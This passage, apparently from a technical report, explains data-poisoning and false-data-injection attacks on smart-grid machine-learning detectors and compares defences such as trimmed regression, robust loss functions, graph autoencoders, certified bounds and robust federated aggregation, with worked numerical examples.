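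A detector that retrains on the same readings it checks has a further problem, because an attacker can poison it too.

### False data that obey the physics

As shown earlier, false readings leave the state-estimation residual unchanged if they describe a different but possible state of the grid. This also holds for the full nonlinear model that operators use. In a simulation by Hoque and colleagues on the 118-bus network, false data moved one voltage angle by about 4° while the test statistic stayed at 417, below the alarm threshold of 539.

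The original 2009 attack required detailed knowledge of the network, but Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, showed that an attacker can do without it. Their program learned from past readings and the general form of the power-flow equations, without knowing the network's line parameters. They tested it on six simulated grids with 14 to 200 buses. When they set the ordinary residual test to flag 5% of honest readings, it flagged no more than 5% of the false ones, so it was no better than flagging readings at random. A learned detector that also relied on residuals missed even more.

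Xiao and Weng argue that no improvement to a residual detector can fix this. The residual is the distance between the readings and the nearest physically possible set of readings, and it is as small for this kind of false data as for genuine data. Running the same test again before training would therefore not help detect the false data.

The attack requires a long record of past readings and the ability to change measurements across the network in a coordinated way. An intruder at one street gateway couldn't do that, and their false readings would still have to agree with those from a transformer meter that reports by another route. The attack is a bigger concern for models trained on a control centre's archive, where anyone who gets into the server may be able to rewrite everything. Signatures from the meters then offer protection that a residual check can't.

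### Readings that are too clean

One defense against these attacks is to check for residuals that are too small. Real meters are noisy, so genuine readings never agree perfectly. In the earlier two-meter example, the attacker added 2 to genuine readings of 9.9 and 10.1, producing false readings of 11.9 and 12.1. A neural network that generates false readings from past data might instead produce 12.0 and 12.0, because it learns the predictable part of the data and smooths out the noise. The usual test flags only large residuals, so it accepts these readings.

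*Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026) adds a lower threshold. Its test uses the same residual statistic as before, but flags the lowest 2.5% of normal values as well as the highest 2.5%. On a 14-bus network, the median of the statistic was 40.2 for genuine readings and between 1.9 and 10.0 for three kinds of generated attack.

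| | Usual test | Test with a lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected, 14 buses | 1–5% | 89–93% |
| Attacks detected, 118 buses | 2–5% | 99% |
| False alarms | 4.4–4.5% | 4.0–4.1% |

The extra step takes less than a microsecond, compared with 45.5 milliseconds for the state estimation on the larger network. A utility that already runs state estimation could therefore add it with almost no added computing time.

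The test needs an accurate description of ordinary noise. Its detection rate for one attack fell to between 70% and 88% when the noise was correlated between meters or didn't follow a normal distribution. A follow-up paper, *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026), examined what happens when operators switch lines in or out. It used the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct and has a maximum of 1. A version that learned its threshold from labelled attacks on one layout averaged above 0.98 on other layouts of four test grids, without retraining. A version that used only honest data scored about 0.64 when the noise was correlated.

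The test's biggest weakness is that an attacker can evade it by adding noise. Liu and colleagues left attackers who do this to future work. The test also can't catch the original 2009 attack, which adds a calculated error to real readings and so keeps their real noise. Xiao and Weng's attack also changes real readings by adding to them, and nobody has published results for the lower threshold against it.

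### Changes that rarely happen

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment*, studied attacks in which a tiny change to the readings causes a large error in the estimated state. In one simulation, the estimate moved by more than 5% while the residual stayed very low.

One detector uses recent readings to find combinations of measurements that hardly ever change, and raises an alarm when one of them does. Physics fixes some of these combinations. If three identical lines form a loop, the flow from bus 1 to bus 3 equals the flow from 1 to 2 plus the flow from 2 to 3, such as 50 = 30 + 20, so the difference between the two sides is always zero. Other combinations could change but rarely do in normal operation, and the ordinary residual doesn't respond when they do.

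Data scientists often rescale each meter's readings separately before looking for patterns, but this destroys the relationships between meters. For example, if three flows satisfy 50 = 30 + 20, dividing them by 10, 3 and 2 gives 5 = 10 + 10, which is false. Li and colleagues instead scale all the readings from one moment by the same number, which keeps the equation true.

The method clearly revealed the attack on simulated networks with 14, 30, 57 and 118 buses. A common outlier detector missed it on all of them, and two neural networks gave false alarms on the larger ones. The method worked up to a noise level of about 0.01 per unit (1% of the base value used for scaling), which is typical of phasor measurement units. Above that level, noise hid the attack. The method's F1 score fell by less than 0.2 when data were missing from up to five meters on the smallest network or up to 134 on the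 largest.

A substation computer can handle the work of checking a new set of readings, which takes roughly 330,000 multiplications for 700 measurements and 235 unknowns. Small changes to the network need only a quick update, but after a major reconfiguration the utility has to fit the method again. The detector sets its threshold by dividing recent scores into a low group and a high group. This procedure can produce a high group even when no readings have been tampered with, so a utility should test it on periods without any attack.

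Li and colleagues also prove that an attacker who learns the grid's structure from noisy records needs a more accurate estimate than the defender does. The defender loses this advantage if the attacker has stolen the utility's own network model.

### How many alarms are false?

Suppose a utility has 10,000 meters that each send 96 readings a day, and an attacker falsifies every reading from ten of them. Of the 960,000 daily readings, 960 are then false. A detector that catches 90% of false readings will flag 864 of these. If its false-alarm rate is 0.1%, it will also flag about 959 of the 959,040 honest readings, so more than half of its alarms will be false.

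At five minutes each, checking the 1,823 alarms would take 152 hours of work a day, or 19 full-time staff. At the 2022 detector's rates of 95% detection and 5% false alarms, the utility would get 912 true alarms and almost 48,000 false ones. Hoque and colleagues calculate that even a single detector with a 2.4% false-alarm rate on two-minute windows would raise about six false alarms per eight-hour shift, and they warn that staff may start to ignore them.

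Grouping the alarms by meter makes poisoned meters much easier to find. A poisoned meter sets off about 86 alarms a day, while an unpoisoned one averages one every ten days. If staff investigate only meters with at least five alarms in a day, they will almost certainly find all ten poisoned meters. If false alarms were independent, staff would investigate an unpoisoned meter about once every five years across all meters. In practice false alarms come in clusters, because a faulty clock affects every reading from a meter and a heatwave affects thousands of meters at once. An attacker who knows the rule could try to stay below the threshold by falsifying only four readings per meter each day.

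False alarms are less of a problem in training, because nobody has to investigate a reading before leaving it out. Removing all 1,823 flagged readings would lower the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 0.01% and discard only 0.1% of the utility's honest data. But the 96 false readings that remain would probably be the ones that look most normal, and the honest readings removed would probably be the most unusual.

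### Quarantine instead of deletion

Chen and colleagues replace flagged readings with forecasts because deleting them could leave too few measurements to compute the state of the grid. A model can usually be trained on data with gaps, and filling them with forecasts would train the new model on the old model's output, including its mistakes.

It is better to quarantine a flagged reading: the utility keeps the original, records which check flagged it, and leaves it out of training until there is further evidence that it is valid. Utility software already supports part of this. Oracle's *About VEE* describes records that hold each measurement as it was before and after validation, so staff can see what changed.

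Deleting flagged readings is most dangerous when they record rare events. Suppose the gateway's one-week window includes a single afternoon above 35 °C, from noon to 6 p.m. The 24 readings from that afternoon make up 3.6% of the window, but they are the only ones that show how much electricity the street uses in such heat. The load is far above the forecast, so the detector flags all of them. If the utility deletes them, the next model will forecast too little load on the next hot day, and the detector will flag that day's readings too. The low forecast could also cause the battery to run out during a heatwave, just as a deliberate attack could.

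Other records can often explain an unusual reading. Under the CPUC rules, a spike after a power cut can be valid, and Oracle's software can check for an outage before it treats zero consumption as an error. To check whether a heatwave explains a street's unusual readings, the utility can compare them with readings from other streets and with the temperature from a second weather service. The evidence should come from somewhere the suspected attacker couldn't reach. If the utility suspects an intruder at the gateway, agreement among the readings from its 200 homes is weak evidence, because the intruder could have changed them all.

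Quarantined readings also need to be reviewed within seven days, because the gateway drops readings after that and a later review would have the same effect as deletion. The utility could store confirmed heatwave readings separately and keep them in the training data for several summers. These readings would need stricter checks than ordinary ones, because a false one would stay in the training data for years instead of a week.

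## Training models that tolerate some poisoned data

Screening will miss some false readings, especially those that look ordinary. A utility can reduce the harm they do by changing how it trains the model. Most such methods give less weight to readings the model fits badly. They work when the false readings stand out from the honest ones, but if the false readings have already skewed the model, these methods can give less weight to the honest readings instead.

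### Trimmed regression

Trimmed regression fits a model, drops the readings with the largest errors and fits the model again to the rest. It then measures the error of every reading against the new model, including the dropped ones, and again drops those with the largest errors. It repeats these steps until the set of dropped readings stops changing.

In the eight-point example, the two false readings at (1, 0) lower w from 1 to 0.505, but they are still farther from the fitted line than any honest reading. Trimming the two readings farthest from the line therefore removes both false ones, and refitting returns w to 1.

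A third false reading at (1, 0) makes the method fail, even if the program knows that it should drop three:

| Fit | w | Error of each false reading | Readings with the three largest errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.405 | 0.405 | Honest ones at 0.8 and 0.7, and one false one |
| Second | 0.313 | 0.313 | Honest ones at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 |
| Third | 0.155 | 0.155 | The same three honest ones |

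The program settles at w = 0.155, which is worse than the 0.405 it would have reached without trimming. Three false readings have enough leverage to pull the first fitted line closer to themselves than to the genuine readings at 0.7 and 0.8. The program drops those two genuine readings, so the next fit moves even closer to the false ones.

The outcome depends on the first fit. In this example, a first fit above about 0.412 leads to w = 1, and one below it leads to w = 0.155. The fit to all 11 readings is just below that threshold, so it leads to w = 0.155. TRIM, the version that Jagielski and colleagues published in 2018, starts from a random subset instead. Of the 165 ways to choose eight of the 11 readings, 79 (48%) lead to w = 1.

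Repeating the process from ten random starts would therefore find the right answer more than 99% of the time. The program can identify that answer by comparing the mean squared error on the readings it kept, which is zero for w = 1 and 0.058 for w = 0.155. This comparison fails if the false readings agree with each other and are as numerous as the honest ones. With eight false readings at (1, 0), a model with w = 0 fits all of them perfectly, so the training error can't show which group of eight is honest.

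Jagielski and colleagues also proved a limit on the damage. If there is at most one false reading for every five honest ones, the best possible choice of readings to drop gives a linear regression whose mean squared error on at least 80% of the honest readings is at most 1.25 times that of a model trained only on clean data. But TRIM may settle on a worse choice, which the proof doesn't cover. In the example with three false readings, the same theorem guarantees that the best choice fits at least five honest readings perfectly, which means w = 1, yet trimming can stop at w = 0.155. In most of the 2018 experiments, TRIM came within 1% of the clean model's error.

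### Guessing how many readings to drop

TRIM has to know how many readings are false, and a utility won't know this. The eight-point example shows what happens when the guess is wrong, starting each time from a fit to all the readings:

| False readings | Readings dropped | Final w |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.671 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.233 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.155 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 |

Guessing too high does no harm here, and even recovers the correct line when three readings are false, but only because every genuine reading lies exactly on the line, so dropping one doesn't change the fit. If the neighbourhood gateway dropped 14% of its window every night to protect against one false day, it would discard 96 totals even when nobody had attacked it, probably including those from the week's only hot afternoon.

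Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, measured this problem and proposed a way to estimate the number of false readings. The usual tuning method, which picks the value that does best on data held back from training, fails here because that data may be poisoned too. Their method, iTrim, runs TRIM with several guesses and stops when dropping more readings barely lowers the training error. The error falls sharply while false readings remain, then levels off. With two false readings in the eight-point example, the mean squared error is 0.101 with nothing dropped, 0.075 with one reading dropped, and zero with two or more.

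The researchers tested iTrim on 26 datasets with seven kinds of model, including neural networks. Their attack kept the inputs of real records but moved the labels to the opposite end of the permitted range. On the warfarin data described earlier, adding 2% false records raised the median model's average error from 8.49 to 11.07, and iTrim brought it back to 8.51. Across all the datasets, iTrim did better than TRIM with a fixed guess that 14% of the data was poisoned, especially when the true rate was much lower.

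These false labels were far from the honest ones, so they produced the sharp drop that iTrim looks for. Many small changes might not produce one, which would leave iTrim with no clear place to stop.

Trimming has also worked on energy data. In *Bi-level Poisoning Attack Model and Countermeasure for Appliance Consumption Data*, Billah, Anwar and colleagues (2021) poisoned models that predict how much electricity a home's appliances use. For one reading of 580 watt-hours, the clean model's prediction was almost exact. Poisoning 5% of the training data changed the prediction by 129% to 146%, depending on the type of regression, and poisoning 10% changed it by 264% to 288%. TRIM brought the models' overall error back to within 1% of the clean models' error. But the experiment gave TRIM the number of false records, so it doesn't show how well TRIM would work when that number has to be estimated.

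### Limiting the pull of large errors

Instead of dropping readings, a program can minimize a different loss. Ordinary regression squares each error, so a reading ten times as far from the line pulls ten times as hard on the model. Other losses weaken the pull of distant readings:

- Absolute loss uses the size of the error without squaring it, so every reading pulls equally hard however far away it is.
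- Huber loss squares errors up to a chosen size β and grows in a straight line beyond it, so the pull increases at first and then stays constant.
- Cauchy loss is β² log(1 + (s/β)²), where s is the error. Its pull is proportional to β²s/(β² + s²), which rises until the error reaches β and then falls towards zero.

If β is 0.1 and a reading's error grows from 0.1 to 1, its pull becomes ten times as strong under squared loss, stays the same under absolute and Huber loss, and falls to about a fifth under Cauchy loss. The next table shows the w that minimizes each of the four losses on the eight honest readings plus two to five false ones at (1, 0). The correct value of w is 1.

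| False readings | Squared | Absolute | Huber (β = 0.1) | Cauchy (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.505 | 1 | 0.902 | 0.990 |
| 3 | 0.405 | 1 | 0.835 | 0.985 |
| 4 | 0.338 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.980 |
| 5 | 0.290 | 0 | 0.072 | 0.014 |

All three alternatives do well with three false readings, where trimming from the ordinary fit failed. But absolute loss breaks down completely at four, even though there are still twice as many honest readings as false ones. Limiting the effect of large errors doesn't limit the leverage of extreme inputs, because in this model each reading's pull on the fit is also multiplied by x. The eight honest values of x add up to 3.6, while the four false readings at x = 1 add up to 4, so the false readings have more pull in total.

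Cauchy loss can also have more than one local minimum, so a fit can settle on the wrong one. With four false readings, a program that starts from the ordinary fit of 0.338 and improves it in small steps ends up near 0.02 instead of 0.98. Trying several starting points helps here too.

Leverage probably also explains why the results for Huber loss differ between two studies. In the 2018 experiments by Jagielski and colleagues, TRIM's error was up to 1,295 times smaller than Huber regression's. In the 2020 warfarin test by Müller and colleagues, Huber regression's average error rose only from 8.40 to 8.46, without any added defense. The 2018 attackers could choose extreme inputs, while the 2020 attackers kept the inputs of real records and changed only the labels.

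### Learning an alarm threshold from 200 homes

A threshold is a constant, so every reading used to learn it has the same leverage, which makes thresholds well suited to robust losses. Bhattacharjee, Islam and Abedzadeh tested several losses on a detector of false smart-meter data, using three years of records from 200 homes (*Robust Anomaly based Attack Detection in Smart Grids under Data Poisoning Attacks*, 2022).

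The detector compares two averages of the homes' consumption, the ordinary mean and the harmonic mean, which is more sensitive to low values. If two homes each use 2 kilowatts, both means are 2 and their ratio is 1. If one of them reports only 1 kilowatt, the ordinary mean falls to 1.5, the harmonic mean to 1.33, and the ratio to 0.89. The detector computes a ratio like this for each day, after a transformation that makes it steadier. It then adds up how far the ratio falls outside its normal range for the time of year over a sliding window of days. It raises an alarm if the total crosses an upper or lower threshold, which it learns from the 2014 and 2015 totals.

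An attacker who poisons those two years of data can widen the thresholds so that later theft stays within them. The researchers tested attacks in which the meters in 20% to 70% of the homes sent readings that were off by an average of 50 to 300 watts per meter from April to June 2014. They also tested an intruder who changed the stored totals directly.

Lowering the meter readings widened the upper threshold as well as the lower one. The normal range for each day is based on an average over several years, so false low readings in spring 2014 also lowered the range for spring 2015. The unaltered readings from 2015 then looked too high, which raised the upper threshold. An attacker could therefore use one kind of poisoning to hide both under-reporting and over-reporting later.

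The researchers measured the damage as the revenue the utility lost to undetected theft over 90 days. By their formula, stealing 100 watts from each of 120 homes costs about $35 a day at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $3,110 over the 90 days if nobody detects it. In every comparison they reported, the utility lost no more revenue with thresholds learned using Cauchy loss than with those learned using the alternatives. They tried one version of Cauchy loss that weighted errors above and below the threshold differently and another that weighted them equally. The equally weighted version allowed the least theft of all the methods compared.

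Cauchy's advantage over Huber follows from the formulas above, although Bhattacharjee and colleagues call it counter-intuitive. A very large total keeps influencing the threshold under Huber loss, but its influence fades under Cauchy loss. Squared loss gave the least protection, and absolute loss did somewhat better against the intruder who changed the stored totals.

Cauchy loss also raised more false alarms. The table shows the average number of days between them, where about 364 means at most one or so a year:

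| Loss | Days between false alarms, no poisoning | Days between false alarms, poisoned meters |
|---|---|---|
| Squared, weighted | 364 | 365 |
| Absolute, weighted | 364 | 334 |
| Huber, weighted | 364 | 314 |
| Huber, equal weights | 45.5 | 253 |
| Cauchy, weighted | 45.5 | 115 |
| Cauchy, equal weights | 45.5 | 104 |

A loss function that ignores large totals also ignores genuine ones, so the thresholds become narrower and unusual but harmless weeks cross them. About eight false alarms a year from 200 homes is manageable, but a utility with a million homes in groups of 200 would get about 40,000. That is a heavy burden if poisoning is rare, and the researchers suggest that utilities choose their own balance between resisting poisoning and avoiding false alarms.

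### Autoencoders, and poison labelled as normal

A detector can also learn what normal data look like without a formula for them. One such detector uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original. After training on normal readings, it reconstructs them well but reconstructs unfamiliar patterns badly, so a large error raises an alarm.

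For example, suppose two feeders always carry equal loads. The simplest autoencoder can store one number instead of two, and it reconstructs (100, 100) perfectly. If someone changes the second reading to 80, the closest pair the autoencoder can produce is (90, 90), which is 14.1 away from the altered readings.

Now suppose that 30% of the training data, which should all be normal, are false pairs of (100, 80). The best single pattern shifts to a second reading about 94% of the first. The false pair is then only 10.5 from the nearest pair the autoencoder can produce, which makes the attack harder to detect. The honest pair is 4.1 away instead of zero, so it looks more suspicious. A larger network might learn both patterns and reconstruct the false pair almost perfectly.

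Takiddin, Ismail and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Graph Autoencoder-Based Detection of False Data Injection Attacks Against Data Poisoning*, tested how much this kind of mislabelling harms detectors. The poison consisted of past attacks that the utility had labelled as normal because nobody had noticed them. Poisoning data this way requires no knowledge of the detector. The researchers simulated six kinds of attack, including small random changes and replays of old readings, on networks with 14, 39 and 118 buses. They trained detectors on data in which up to 30% of the samples labelled normal were false, then tested them on network layouts that weren't in the training data.

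Their own detector is a graph autoencoder, which uses a map of the network to learn how readings at connected buses change together, and also how they change over time. These are the results on the 118-bus network, for detectors trained on several layouts:

| Detector | Detection rate, clean | Detection rate, 30% poisoned | False-alarm rate, clean | False-alarm rate, 30% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
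| Statistical forecast | 66.1% | 47.9% | 42.1% | 60.2% |
| Sequential ensemble | 87.9% | 78.0% | 10.1% | 19.5% |
| Graph network trained on labelled attacks | 96.1% | 87.2% | 2.6% | 11.1% |
| Graph autoencoder | 99.1% | 97.5% | 0.3% | 2.2% |

Across all the networks and training methods, 30% poisoning lowered the existing detectors' detection rates by 9 to 29 percentage points and the graph autoencoder's by 1.6 to 3.7 points. At 10% poisoning, the existing detectors lost about 2 to 7 points and the graph autoencoder lost less than one.

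The graph autoencoder's false-alarm rate rose more noticeably, from 0.3% to 2.2%. With a decision every 15 minutes, that is an increase from about two false alarms a week to about two a day.

The sequential ensemble in the table passes readings through an autoencoder and then through further network layers. Some of the same researchers proposed a detector of this type for electricity theft in 2021, and Takiddin and colleagues describe it as highly robust to poisoned smart-meter data. On the simulated networks, however, the ensemble lost 10 to 14 points of detection when trained on several layouts. Robustness in one task may not carry over to another, and using an autoencoder evidently does not by itself make a detector robust.

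The researchers credit the graph autoencoder's resistance to its use of the network map and of patterns over time. That is plausible, but they didn't remove each part in turn to see which mattered. They also used a mixture of generic attacks as the poison. When they looked at each kind of attack separately, the strongest ones lowered detection by up to 6.5 points. An attacker who knew the detector could repeat one false pattern until the autoencoder learned it, as in the two-feeder example.

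The detector also needs some trustworthy data. It trains on samples labelled normal, but the researchers chose its alarm threshold using a separate set that contained correctly labelled attacks and no poisoned samples.

### Using a few trusted examples to tune the defence

Utilities increasingly use central software to control solar panels and batteries on their networks. If an attacker changes the commands it sends, an inverter could disturb the voltage on its street. One defence is to put a small model at each inverter that predicts the command from local conditions and raises an alarm if the one the inverter receives is too different. But the model learns from past commands, and an attacker may have falsified those too.

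*Defense against Joint Poisoning and Evasion Attacks* (ul Abdeen, Roy and colleagues, 2024) addresses this combination of poisoning and later evasion with a linear regression that has just four coefficients. During training, the program can attribute part of any large error to bad data, but doing so incurs a penalty set by λ. If a command is 5 units from its predicted value and λ is 1, the program attributes 4 units to bad data, and only the remaining 1 unit affects the fit. The researchers proved that this is equivalent to using Huber loss with β equal to λ.

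The paper's main addition is its method for choosing λ. Raising λ lets the model use more useful information but weakens its protection against poison. The method uses 200 trusted examples, 20% of them labelled as attacks, to find the combination of λ and alarm threshold that best separates attacks from normal commands. The other 1,000 training examples are unlabelled and may include poisoned data.

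They tested this on a simulated 13-bus feeder. The next table shows the hardest case, in which the attacker falsified 30% of the 1,000 examples by 100%. The ordinary method uses least squares, with a threshold tuned on the same 200 trusted examples.

| Size of the later attack | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust | Attacks detected, ordinary | Attacks detected, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 71.1% | 83.6% | 47.3% | 63.2% |
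| 70% | 76.9% | 93.4% | 59.0% | 83.2% |
| 100% | 83.5% | 92.9% | 69.4% | 81.6% |

With 10% of the examples poisoned, the two methods were usually within three percentage points of each other in accuracy. The robust method is therefore most useful against heavy poisoning, but even then it missed more than a third of the smaller attacks. The study didn't test the methods without poisoning, so it is unknown how much accuracy, if any, the robust method loses on clean data. Getting 200 trusted examples may also be difficult. Few utilities have 40 confirmed attacks on their inverters, so most would probably have to simulate them.

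### Proving a limit on the damage

These results come from particular attacks, and another attack might do more harm. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for calculating the most harm that any attack could do within set limits. The defender specifies how many readings an attacker could alter and by how much. At every training step, the method calculates a range of possible values for each of the model's parameters that covers anything the attacker could have done within those limits. It uses the final ranges to calculate the worst possible error or the highest possible success rate of a backdoor. It assumes that the attacker knows everything about the model and its training data.

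The eight-point example shows how this works and why the limit can be much too cautious. Suppose the attacker can change one of the eight labels by up to 0.5. Training starts at w = 0, and each step adds half the sum of x(y − wx) over the eight readings. The label at x = 0.8 has the most influence. Changing it by 0.5 can move w by 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2 in the first step.

| Step | w without an attack | Range an attacker can actually reach | Range the method guarantees |
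|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 0.82 to 1.22 | 0.82 to 1.22 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.80 to 1.20 | 0.40 to 1.60 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.80 to 1.20 | −0.42 to 2.42 |

The guarantee holds at every step, but the range soon becomes too wide to be useful. To find the lowest possible w, the method starts from the bottom of the previous range but subtracts the correction for the top. No real attack could put w at both ends of the range at once. The researchers acknowledge that their ranges can be loose and that finding the exact ones is too hard for most neural networks. A wide range therefore doesn't show that a model is vulnerable, but a narrow one is strong evidence that it is safe from the attacks the defender specified.

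The method doesn't change ordinary training if the attacker can alter each reading only by a limited amount. Without that limit, the utility has to cap each reading's influence on every training step, which could affect accuracy. Sosnin and colleagues tested the method on data that included energy consumption, medical images and driving.

They also describe an older method with a proven limit, which splits the training data into many separate parts, trains a model on each and combines their predictions. The gateway could train seven models, one on each day of its window, and use the median of their forecasts. Suppose the six honest models forecast 96, 98, 99, 101, 102 and 104 kilowatts, and a model trained on a false day forecasts 60. The average falls from 100 to 94, but the median is 99. Whatever the false day contains, the median stays between 99 and 101.

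This protection works as long as fewer than half of the models are corrupted, so four false days would defeat it. If each model also used the previous day's load as an input, one false day would corrupt two models, and two separate false days could be enough. Predictions could also be much less accurate on clean data, because a model trained only on a Sunday would have little information about Mondays.

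### What would run on the gateway

The methods differ most in what the utility must know beforehand and in how much computing they need:

| Method | What the utility needs | Cost on clean data | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed regression | An estimate of how many readings are false | Loses unusual honest readings | 0.02 seconds on average in the test by Billah and colleagues |
| iTrim | A sharp drop in training error once the false readings are gone | Loses honest readings if it drops too many | 1.6 minutes on average, using about six cores of a server |
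| Cauchy loss for thresholds | Data for choosing β | About eight false alarms a year instead of one | Small, since it learns only two constants |
| Graph autoencoder | A network map and correctly labelled attacks | None apparent, as it was also the best detector on clean data | 5 to 7 hours of training on a graphics card, then about 2 milliseconds per decision |
| Robust regression at inverters | 200 trusted, labelled examples | Not tested | Small enough for an inverter, by design |
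| Guaranteed parameter ranges | A limit on what the attacker can alter | None if changes to each reading are limited | Extra calculations at every training step |

Trimmed regression with several random starts is the easiest method to add to the street gateway. Jagielski and colleagues found that TRIM needed a few dozen rounds at most, so ten starts would mean a few hundred small regressions on 672 totals, which a 1.2 gigahertz board can finish in seconds. iTrim's running time was measured on much larger datasets and more complicated models, so a version for one street's linear model should be far quicker. The graph autoencoder belongs at a control centre, which has the network map and can retrain it weekly or monthly.

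Trimming should protect the gateway reasonably well against one false day. Two false days make up 29% of its window, slightly more than the 27% at which trimming failed in the eight-point example. The gateway's false readings may have less leverage than the false points in that example, so it could tolerate a larger share of them, but a utility would have to test this on its own data.

Neither trimming nor a robust loss helps if an intruder lowers every stored total by 10%, because the regression fits the altered totals as well as it fitted the originals. As with screening, the utility would need data that the intruder couldn't reach, such as the transformer meter's readings.

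## Protecting a model that many edge devices train together

A gateway that trains alone learns only from its own 200 homes. If its street has not had a heatwave since the panels and air conditioners were installed, its model has no examples of one. Federated learning would let it learn from other gateways' data, but one corrupted gateway could then affect the forecasts of all the others.

### One round of training

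Training proceeds in rounds, and each round has four steps:

1. The coordinating server sends the current shared model to the gateways.
2. Each gateway trains the model a little further on its own readings.
3. Each gateway sends back its new parameters and the number of readings it used.
4. The server combines the parameters into a new shared model.

Uddin, Rahman and Nguyen (2024), in *False Data Injection Attack Detection in Edge-based Smart Metering Networks*, combine them with the usual weighted average:

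w = Σ (nₘ/n) wₘ

Here wₘ stands for the parameters from gateway m, nₘ is the number of readings it trained on, and n is the total for all gateways. If one gateway sends a parameter value of 1.0 after training on 672 readings and another sends 1.3 after training on 1,344, the new value is 1.2. In the simulation, each participant made five passes over its data per round, and training lasted 100 rounds.

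The weights depend on how many readings each gateway reports. If the first gateway falsely reported 67,200 readings, the result would be 1.006, almost exactly the value it sent. A utility can prevent this by checking the reported count against the length of the training window or by giving every gateway the same weight.

Large systems sometimes add regional servers that combine the updates from nearby gateways and pass the result to the central server. Li, Liu and colleagues found in *Clustered Federated Learning for Generalizable FDIA Detection in Smart Grids* (2025) that five such servers cut the average delay per round from 320 to 270 seconds on a slow connection. But the central server receives only regional averages, so it is less likely to detect one odd gateway. An intruder on a regional server could also falsify the result for the whole region.

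### Poisoned readings and falsified updates

A customer who tampers with a meter poisons the gateway's data, which the gateway's training program then turns into an update. An intruder who controls the gateway's software can skip the training and send any numbers they like as the update. Researchers call this model poisoning, and it can corrupt the shared model even when the training data is untouched.

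Falsified updates are usually more dangerous than poisoned training data. An attacker who can change only the data has no direct control over the parameters, as Zhang and Sikdar (2025) note in *Targeted Adversarial Poisoning Attack Against Robust Aggregation in Federated Learning*. Averaging also dilutes each gateway's contribution. If 99 gateways send 1.0, the hundredth has to send −49 to bring the average to 0.5. Training on believable readings is unlikely to produce −49, but an intruder who can falsify the update can send that value directly.

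The server can't use most of the screening checks described earlier, because the readings stay on the gateways. It receives only model parameters, and a strange value might come from an attack, a broken meter or a street with unusual but genuine readings. The gateways can run the checks before training, which helps against dishonest customers, but an intruder who controls a gateway can switch the checks off.

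### Rules that limit the influence of a few gateways

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule whose result a few gateways can't easily change. Suppose five equally weighted gateways send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 and −8 for the same parameter. The mean is −0.8, which has the wrong sign even though four of the five values are close to 1.

The median, the middle value after sorting, is 1.0. The trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. It gives 0.97, slightly below 1.0, because it drops the honest 1.1 along with the −8. On a model with many parameters, both rules treat each parameter separately. Zhang and Sikdar warn that the rules can therefore miss an update whose values look normal individually but not in combination.

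Krum compares whole updates instead. It adds up the squared distances from each update to its nearest neighbours and picks the update with the lowest total. The number of neighbours is the number of gateways, minus the number that might be malicious, minus two. With five gateways and one suspected attacker, Krum uses two neighbours. The totals are 0.01 for each update of 1.0, 0.02 for 0.9 and 1.1, and about 160 for −8, so Krum picks 1.0. This discards every other gateway's update. A variant called Multi-Krum keeps more of them by averaging several of the updates with the lowest totals.

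A server with a small set of clean data can also compute its own update and compare the others with it. In a method called FLTrust, an update gets a high trust score if it points in nearly the same direction as the server's, and zero if it points the opposite way. If the server's update to two parameters is (1, 1), an update of (1.2, 0.8) scores 0.98, (3, −1) scores 0.45, and (−1, −1) scores 0 and gets no weight. Some researchers object that the server in federated learning isn't supposed to hold any participant's data. This objection should matter less to a utility, which can use readings from its own transformer meters.

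Clustering sorts the updates into groups by similarity and keeps the group that seems honest. Simple versions always make two groups and keep the larger, so they discard honest updates when there is no attack and keep the malicious ones when attackers are in the majority.

Most of these rules need a majority of the devices to be honest, and some can fail even then. If two of the five gateways are malicious and send −8 while the others send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, the median is still 0.9, but a trimmed mean that drops one value from each end falls to −2.0. If a third gateway also sent −8, the median would fall to −8.

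*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) cites earlier findings that an attacker typically has to control about 20% of the participants to succeed. For a utility with 5,000 gateways, that means breaking into about 1,000 of them. But an intruder on the server that manages the gateways could control all 5,000 at once, and then no rule for combining their updates would protect the model.

### When the odd update is honest

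Now suppose the fifth gateway is honest and sends −2 instead of −8. The parameter is the change in a neighbourhood's midday load, in kilowatts, for each extra degree of temperature. Four neighbourhoods use more air conditioning on warm days. The fifth draws less from the grid on those days because they are usually sunny there and most of its roofs have solar panels.

The mean is now 0.4, while the median, the trimmed mean and Krum give the same results as before because they remove the solar neighbourhood from the model entirely. On a day that is 10 degrees warmer, a model using the median of 1.0 forecasts a rise of 10 kilowatts there, but the load falls by 20, so the forecast is 30 kilowatts too high. With the mean, the forecast would be 24 kilowatts too high in the solar neighbourhood and about 6 too low in the others. Robust aggregation makes the forecast for the solar neighbourhood somewhat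 worse, but it was already bad because one number can't describe both kinds of neighbourhood.

The loss becomes more serious as the grid changes. The solar neighbourhood's update contains information that the model will need when other neighbourhoods install panels, but the median discards it every round. Once three of the five neighbourhoods have panels, the median jumps from about 1 to −2, and the forecast becomes wrong for the other two.

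Differences between honest participants' data can reduce a model's accuracy as much as an attack can. Li and colleagues trained a detector of false data on simulated grids and varied how much the participants' data differed. On a 300-bus network, the accuracy of a detector trained with ordinary averaging fell from 93.8% with similar data to 81.2% with very different data, although nobody was attacking the training. With their own method, which sorts each participant's data into similar groups before training, accuracy fell from 95.7% to 89.7%.

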